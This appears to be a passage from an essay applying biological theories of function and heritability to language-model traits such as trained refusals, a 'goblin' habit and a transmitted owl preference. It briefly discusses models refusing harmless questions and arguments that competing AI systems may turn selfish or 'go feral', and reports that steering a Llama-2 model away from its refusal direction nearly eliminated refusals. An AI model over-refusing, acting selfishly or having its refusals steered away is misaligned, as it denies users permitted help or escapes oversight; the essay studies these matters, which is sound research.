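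Their main argument concerns preference tuning. If human raters compare pairs of answers and choose the more accurate one, training makes such answers more likely. Internal states that track the facts help the model produce the preferred answers, and training strengthens them for that reason. The two philosophers distinguish the model's immediate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions such as describing the world correctly. They argue more tentatively that pretraining can also create ultimate functions. For instance, a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop internal states that track the position on the board.

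*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, challenges this use of selection history. It concludes that the internal states of pretrained models represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning shifts them towards representing what people believe rather than the world.

This disagreement is another case of the distinction between selection of a trait and selection for it. Suppose raters judge 1,000 pairs of answers, and their beliefs are correct for 950 of them. An internal state that tracks the facts and one that tracks the raters' beliefs would do equally well on those 950. On the other 50, training would favour the one that tracks the raters' beliefs. Training would then select for agreement with the raters, and accuracy would mostly accompany it, as weight accompanies warmth in the bears' coats. The challenge is therefore strong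 where raters rely on memory. It is weaker where they look up the answer, or where a program checks it by running the model's code, because success then depends more directly on the facts.

Even if training gives functions to parts of a model, it may be unclear which part has them. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that many AI systems now combine several models with tools and external memory, and ask whether the base model, a planning module or the whole system bears a representation. The same question arises for behavioural traits. If a chatbot is polite only because of its system prompt, politeness may be a function of the product but not of anything in the weights.

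Researchers also disagree about how closely AI development resembles natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has argued that competition between AI systems meets Lewontin's three conditions and will therefore favour selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that these conditions are only a minimum. Developers plan their changes and often make large ones. They also borrow improvements from competitors, which makes AI lineages more tangled than the family trees of animals. Boudry and Friederich think a better comparison is domestication, in which breeders deliberately choose traits such as docility.

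Domestication can still create selected-effect functions, since it involves variation, inheritance and differences in success. But these functions will mostly be effects that developers or users liked or that automatic graders scored highly, and rarely effects that help a model survive on its own. Boudry and Friederich accept that this could change if AI systems "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

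A function that comes from people's past choices doesn't depend on what they want now. Garson makes this point about biological traits and artefacts that people have selected. If goblins spread because they made answers more playful, making answers more playful remains their selected-effect function even after OpenAI decided to get rid of them. Their deployment function, if they had one, would have ended with that decision.

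### Four traits compared

A trained refusal is the clearest case of an inherited trait with a function. If preference tuning or reinforcement learning favoured refusals over harmful answers to the same requests, and the grader was responding to the harm, then refusal has the function of preventing harmful answers under all the historical theories. It also has a causal role in keeping the model safe, and the developer intended it. If the refusals came only from supervised fine-tuning on examples, no answers competed, so whether refusal has a selected-effects function depends on whether gradient descent itself counts as selection. It would still have a derived function from the developer's intentions.

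Shea's distinction between a function and the conditions for its success helps to explain unnecessary refusals. The function of red-headed finches' aggression is to win nest holes, but in the past it succeeded when the resident bird was one that would give way. Similarly, refusals succeeded in training when the request was harmful. A model that refuses a harmless question is repeating the behaviour where that condition does not hold.

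**The goblin habit** has a selected-effect function only if mentioning goblins raised the scores of Nerdy answers. If playful writing raised the scores and goblins merely came with it, they were a by-product. The reward did not apply to ordinary answers, so goblins in those answers were probably a side effect of changes to shared weights, whatever their function in Nerdy answers. On the deployment theory, goblins that made Nerdy answers more playful served OpenAI's purpose even though nobody had asked for them, like the minerals in Roman concrete. GPT-5.5 had no Nerdy personality, so its goblins did not serve that purpose.

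Naming owls was not a selected effect of **the owl preference**, because nothing in the experiment favoured answers that named owls. But Blank and colleagues found that students learn an internal direction similar to the teacher's, and training strengthens this direction because it makes the teacher's numbers more probable. If such training counts as selection, the direction may have the function of predicting those numbers, with the preference for owls as a by-product. On the deployment theory, the preference has a function within the experiment, because the researchers used it as a marker to detect transmission, but it would have none in a commercial chatbot.

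A fine-tuned model may inherit a cognitive bias of the kind that Itzhak and colleagues traced to the base model. Developers did not ask for the bias, and the fine-tuning data were not meant to produce or remove it, so its survival is not evidence that it has a function. Pretraining might have given it one, since imitating human errors could help a model predict human text. However, the OLMo and T5 base models barely showed these biases before fine-tuning. For pretraining to have given the underlying disposition a function, the disposition would need to have improved prediction in some other way, and the bias itself would be a by-product.

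| Account | Trained refusal | Goblin habit | Owl preference | Untrained bias | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected effects | Yes, if refusals beat harmful answers | Only if goblins themselves raised scores | No | Probably not | Scores of otherwise identical answers with and without the trait |
| Contribution to fitness, without rivals | Yes | Only if goblins helped answers or models to be kept | No | Only if it helped the base to be kept or reused | Whether developers would have kept the ancestor without the trait |
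| Differential retention | Yes | Only if goblins themselves raised scores | No, though the internal direction may have one | Not from mere survival | Which competing dispositions weakened during training, and why |
| Causal role | Yes, in keeping answers safe | Yes, if they add to a playful style | Yes, in choosing a favourite animal | Possibly, in how the model makes choices | The effect of removing the trait on a chosen capacity |
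| Designers' or users' intentions | Yes | Only in Nerdy answers, if they added to playfulness | Only as a marker in the experiment | No | The purpose of the system, and the trait's contribution to it |

The verdicts on refusal are better supported than those on the goblins. Developers often state that they train models to refuse, and anyone can test whether a model does so. The goblin verdicts depend on how a private reward model would score edited answers, which only OpenAI could test.

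### Why transmission does not settle function

Researchers show that a trait was transmitted by comparing the descendants of a model that had it with the descendants of a similar model that did not. To show that the trait has a selected-effect function, they have to compare variants of it and find out whether the variants' effects helped some of them to be kept or copied.

The Price equation has a separate term for each of these questions, one for transmission and one for selection. Suppose two unrelated habits, A and B, each appear in 20 per cent of a model's answers and pass perfectly to new answers modelled on them. The developer keeps 90 per cent of the answers with A and 50 per cent of those without it, so the share with A rises to 31 per cent in the next round. Habit B does not affect which answers the developer keeps, so its share stays at 20 per cent. Measuring only the resemblance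 between parents and offspring would miss this difference, because the resemblance is perfect for both habits. The rise in A does not show whether there was selection for A or for something that accompanied it.

Models can also inherit traits with different functions in similar ways. In the owl experiment, the researchers filtered answers by format, so their choice did not favour a liking for owls. Aden-Ali and colleagues chose training examples to make a model reply in Spanish. In both experiments, an outsider who saw only the trained model and its data would find an unexpected trait and apparently unrelated text. To tell the two cases apart, the outsider would need to know how the researchers chose the examples.

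## Properties that are the same in every copy

A company may run thousands of exact copies of a model at once. These copies have the same weights, so they share any tendency that the weights fully determine. Such a property is easy to predict but hard to study, because it doesn't vary among the copies, while heritability is a measure of variation and selection requires competing variants.

### Inherited without being heritable

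Genes cause nearly everyone to develop five fingers on each hand, yet Block (1995) points out in *How heritability misleads about race* that the heritability of finger number is almost certainly very low. Most people with an unusual number lost a finger in an accident or developed differently before birth, for instance because their mothers took the drug thalidomide. Genes for extra fingers are rare in humans, so most of the small variation in finger number is environmental.

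Block calls finger number genetically determined, meaning that genes cause the trait in any normal environment. But a trait can be highly heritable without being genetically determined. When only women wore earrings, wearing them was highly heritable because it correlated with a difference in chromosomes. Similarly, if every company's chat service tells its own model what name to give, the stated name will correlate perfectly with the base model, even if nothing in the weights produces it.

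Block also imagines a million clones of the politician Newt Gingrich, raised in very different environments. Their IQs would vary but their genes would not, so

V(G) / V(P) = 0 / V(E) = 0

If the environments had no effect either, the formula would give 0/0, which is undefined. Both results can occur with models. Suppose a developer sends 100 requests to each of 1,000 copies of a model that refuses such requests 90 per cent of the time. Because tokens are chosen randomly, the measured rates vary around 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. None of this variance comes from ancestry, so the heritability is zero. If the developer removes all randomness and gives every copy the same requests, the rates are identical and the heritability is undefined. In both cases, the copies refuse because of the weights they inherited.

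If every copy has a property, researchers can still calculate its heritability by adding models that lack it to the comparison. Block finds a similar idea in Sober's work, where finger number becomes highly heritable if the population includes animals with different numbers of digits. Block replies that suitable species may not exist, and that merely possible ones cannot count because every trait is heritable relative to some range of possible species. Developers can often build the missing variant of a model, but the heritability then depends on what they choose to build. Suppose all 1,000 copies of model A refuse a request, and a researcher adds 1,000 copies of model B that all comply. Ancestry now accounts for all the variance, so the heritability goes from undefined to 1 even though model A has not changed.

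A trait that every member of a group shares may also come from the environment. Block recounts an example of Lewontin's in which someone plants two handfuls of ordinary seed corn from the same bag, one in a good nutrient solution and the other in a poor one. Conditions are uniform within each group, so all the height differences within a group are genetic. But every plant in the second group is stunted because of the poor solution. Similarly, a company's models might all give short answers because they share a system prompt, while the remaining differences in length depend on their base models.

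### How many observations a thousand copies provide

Researchers often question one model many times and treat the answers as a large sample. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) lists this as a common error called pseudoreplication, which means counting dependent observations as independent.

The size of the error follows from a short formula. If *n* observations each have variance σ² and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

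(σ² / *n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

For independent observations it would be σ² / *n*. The correlated observations are therefore worth

*n*_eff = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Statisticians call the denominator the design effect. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand observations are worth about ten. With a correlation of 1, they are worth one.

For copies of a model, the right value of ρ depends on what a researcher wants to estimate. If it is how often that model refuses, more answers give a more precise estimate. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) accepts that separate answers to the same prompt may be independent draws from one model's output, but warns against treating them like answers from separate people.

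Copies from a single training run share the same chance variation, so testing many of them reveals little about what the training recipe tends to produce. Suppose the true refusal rates of re-runs vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a test of 100 requests adds a sampling error of 3 points. Two copies from the same run then have a correlation, ρ, of 100 / (100 + 9), or about 0.92. A thousand such copies give as much information about the recipe as 1.09 separately trained models, and adding more would hardly help, because the effective sample size, *n*_eff, can never exceed 1/ρ. Testing two re-runs would reveal more. If the test has no sampling error, ρ is 1 and the thousand copies count as one training run.

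The same problem arises when researchers repeat each question. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, had each model answer 225 short scenarios 30 times each at temperature zero. Treating all 6,750 answers as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated scores on coding problems, so even unlimited repetition would be worth at most 1.7 independent scores per problem.

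Using different models helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how one sentence relates to another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. The 2.18 figure applies to errors on that test and may differ for other traits, but a property that nine models share may still have far fewer than nine independent origins.

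### Four reasons for constancy

A property can be the same in every copy for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different test.

The architecture fixes some properties in every copy. For example, an ordinary language model's weights do not change while it answers, so it retains nothing from one conversation to the next unless a developer adds a memory. The same would be true of a model retrained on completely different text. A developer can test this explanation by letting the system save notes from one conversation and read them in the next, which should allow it to retain information.

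A developer may train several candidate models, test them on dangerous requests and release only one that refuses. Every copy of that model then refuses, partly because the developer selected for refusal. This selection cannot be detected from the released weights. Confirming it requires training records showing that some candidates lacked the trait and that the developer rejected them for that reason.

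A property can be the same in every copy simply because nobody has varied it. For example, all of a company's chat models may end their turns with the same special marker because every training example contained it. Other companies' models use different markers and work just as well, so the architecture does not require any particular one.

Training failed in two of van der Wal and colleagues' ten largest runs, and every exact copy of those two models has the same fault. The best way to test whether the training recipe always produces the fault is to re-run it with a new random seed. The other eight runs avoided the fault, which shows that the recipe does not make it inevitable.

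A single property can have more than one of these explanations. Copies of a released chatbot all refuse because they share weights, but the developer may have selected those weights because they produce refusals. The explanation also depends on which models are compared. The architecture fixes forgetting among models whose weights never change in use. But if a developer rejected a design that learns from its users because it remembered too much, the developer selected for forgetting when choosing between designs.

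If a property reappears when developers re-run training with several new seeds, it probably did not depend on a lucky run, but the architecture could still fix it, the training could favour it, or all the data could contain it.

### Selection after the variation has gone

Successful selection removes the variation it depends on. A yes-or-no trait that appears in a share *p* of answers has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose half of a model's answers show the trait at first, and each round of training doubles its odds. After ten rounds the odds are 1,024 to 1, and the variance has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.001. Someone who studied only the final model would find almost no variation for selection to act on, even though selection had made the trait nearly universal.

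According to Amundson and Lauder (1994), biologists who study the form and function of organisms consider it virtually impossible to identify past selection on a particular structure. Developers can more easily identify past selection on a model's properties if they kept the earlier checkpoints and the scores of the answers they rejected.

Selection can also continue after a trait has become universal, by removing new versions that lose it. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, builds on this idea with a "modern history" theory, in which a trait's functions are the effects that led selection to maintain it recently. These can differ from the trait's first function. For example, feathers may have first spread because they kept animals warm, and selection may have kept them more recently because they allow flight. A maintained trait need not be universal. Garson suggests that selection can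 hold a trait at a frequency as low as that of female-looking males in the ruff, a wading bird, where they make up about 1 per cent of males.

Maintenance could have a large effect on a model. Suppose each new version has a 5 per cent chance of losing its parent's tendency to refuse, and no version regains it. Without any checks, about 60 per cent of lineages would still have the tendency after ten generations. If the developer discards every version that has lost it and trains a replacement, all the released versions will have it. The public would then see no variation, because the evidence of selection would be in the discarded versions.

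Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, objects that a useful trait may persist without recent selection for its useful effect. Inferior variants may not exist, or they may disappear for another reason. For example, a mutation might make a bird's feathers worse for both flight and warmth. If the chicks that carry it die of cold before they can fly, selection has maintained the normal feathers for their warmth. Schwartz gives a real example of such a hidden effect. Researchers bred mice without a gene called Syk to study its role in the immune system, but most of the mice died before or just after birth, apparently because their blood vessels had not developed properly.

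A developer's records can mislead in the same way. A damaged checkpoint that no longer refuses dangerous requests may also write broken code, and the developer may reject it because of the code. The records therefore have to include the reason for each rejection.

Schwartz proposes a "continuing usefulness" theory instead. A trait has the function F if selection once favoured it for doing F, however long ago, and doing F has recently made an important contribution to survival and reproduction. A trait can make this recent contribution even if it has no competing variants. A chatbot's refusals would meet both conditions if preference tuning once favoured them over harmful answers and they still help keep the model in use.

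The function of the goblin habit can depend on which theory is used. If the habit spread because goblins made Nerdy answers more playful, that effect is still its function on any theory where selection at any time is enough. On Schwartz's theory it probably isn't, because OpenAI was trying to suppress the habit in GPT-5.5, so the habit no longer helped the model to be kept or copied. The habit would then be a vestige, like the eyes of naked mole rats, which were once favoured for sight but no longer provide it.

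A safety check that no version has ever failed is a harder case, because Godfrey-Smith's theory requires actual selection and there has been none. Schwartz quotes a slightly broader definition from Griffiths's *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions* that also counts selection that would have occurred if mutations had not been unexpectedly rare. A developer can test whether the check would have worked by submitting a version deliberately trained not to refuse. If that version passes, the check was not maintaining the trait.

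### Causal roles without natural variation

Researchers cannot learn the causal role of a part from natural variation if the part is identical in every copy. Calculating a correlation means dividing by the standard deviation of each variable, and here one of those is zero, so the correlation is undefined. Researchers have to create the variation themselves. For claims that a particular mechanism produces a model's behaviour, Lin requires experiments such as ablation, which disables part of the model, or activation patching, which replaces activations from one run with those from another.

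König and colleagues' steering experiment involves the internal refusal direction of their Llama-2 model. Every copy of the model normally has the same direction, so comparing copies would reveal nothing about it.

As with the mice without Syk, removing part of a model can have unexpected effects. A model might stop refusing because the intervention damaged its ability to understand requests. Researchers can check for this by testing the model on harmless tasks and by repeating the experiment with random directions of the same size. If removing a part changes nothing, that part may still normally contribute to the behavior, because another part of the model may compensate for its loss.

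Identical copies do have one advantage for this kind of study, which is that they supply a standard for malfunction. Godfrey-Smith points out that, even on Cummins's theory, a component malfunctions if it cannot do what other examples of the same component do in their systems. If a file error damages one copy of a chatbot and it stops refusing requests, researchers can use the undamaged copies to see what the faulty part normally contributes.

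### Are constant properties only background conditions?

One could argue that a property found in every copy of a model is a background condition and should not be assigned a function. Similarly, people usually say that a match caused a fire and leave out the oxygen, because oxygen is nearly always present.

The objection is correct that a property shared by all copies cannot explain why one copy behaves differently from another. But functions usually explain other things, such as why a trait exists or how a system does something. Having a heart does not explain why some living people are healthier than others, since they all have one, but the heart's function is still to pump blood.

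A part that never varies can also matter to selection. Buller considers a complex trait whose versions all share one part. That part did not affect which version was selected, but the selected version could not have worked without it, so Buller argues that it should have a function too. Suppose a developer's candidate models differ in how well they recognise dangerous requests, but all write refusals in the same way. If the developer chose which model to release based on its refusals, the shared way of writing them did not affect the choice, but the refusals depended on it.

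Some constants do belong in the background, however. Buller discusses the biologist George Williams's example of flying fish, which must return to the water to survive. Their weight brings them back, but no gene could make a fish weightless, so selection could never have favoured weight over its absence. But fish can inherit different weights, and a particular weight could have a function if it made their glides more efficient.

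Godfrey-Smith gives a similar example in which an inevitable effect is sometimes useful. Fruit flies develop faster in the heat and end up smaller. Larger flies resist drying out better, which helps where the air is dry. For a population in the Middle East, the cool places are the dry ones, so the flies grow larger where size helps them. Around Puerto Rico the warm places are dry, so the same metabolism makes the flies smaller where they would benefit from being large. Godfrey-Smith concludes that adjusting size to humidity is not a function of the flies' metabolism, even in the Middle East, because the effect is an unavoidable result of how the flies are built.

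A chatbot's lack of memory protects people's privacy when several of them share an account, but it is a nuisance when a student returns to the same tutor every day. The architecture produces both effects, but protecting privacy is a selected-effect function only if somebody chose or kept the design for that reason.

The objection therefore applies to properties that could not have turned out differently, given the process that produced the model. Researchers can often test whether a property is of this kind by trying to build a model in which it differs. If they succeed, selection for the property was possible, though they would still need evidence that it happened.

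### A form for functional descriptions

A claim about the function of a constant property is easier to check if it follows a standard form:

*Among [comparison set], [property] is constant because [reason]. It has the [causal-role or selected-effect] function of [effect], and the evidence is [evidence].*

The refusal direction in König and colleagues' Llama-2 model gives the following entries.

| Part of the form | Entry |
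|---|---|
| Comparison set | Exact, unsteered copies of this Llama-2 model |
| Property | An internal refusal direction |
| Reason for constancy | Copied exactly, since the copies share all their weights |
| Type of function | Causal role |
| Effect | Helping the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Evidence | Steering away from the direction raised failures to refuse from 1 to 97 per cent of 100 requests, but without a control using random directions |

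The comparison set excludes re-runs because the experiment did not test whether the same recipe would produce such a direction again. If several re-runs did produce it, the set could include them, but exact copying would no longer explain why the property was constant. To claim that the direction also has a selected-effect function, Meta would need training records showing that refusals competed with harmful answers, and evidence that training strengthened the direction because it helped produce the refusals.
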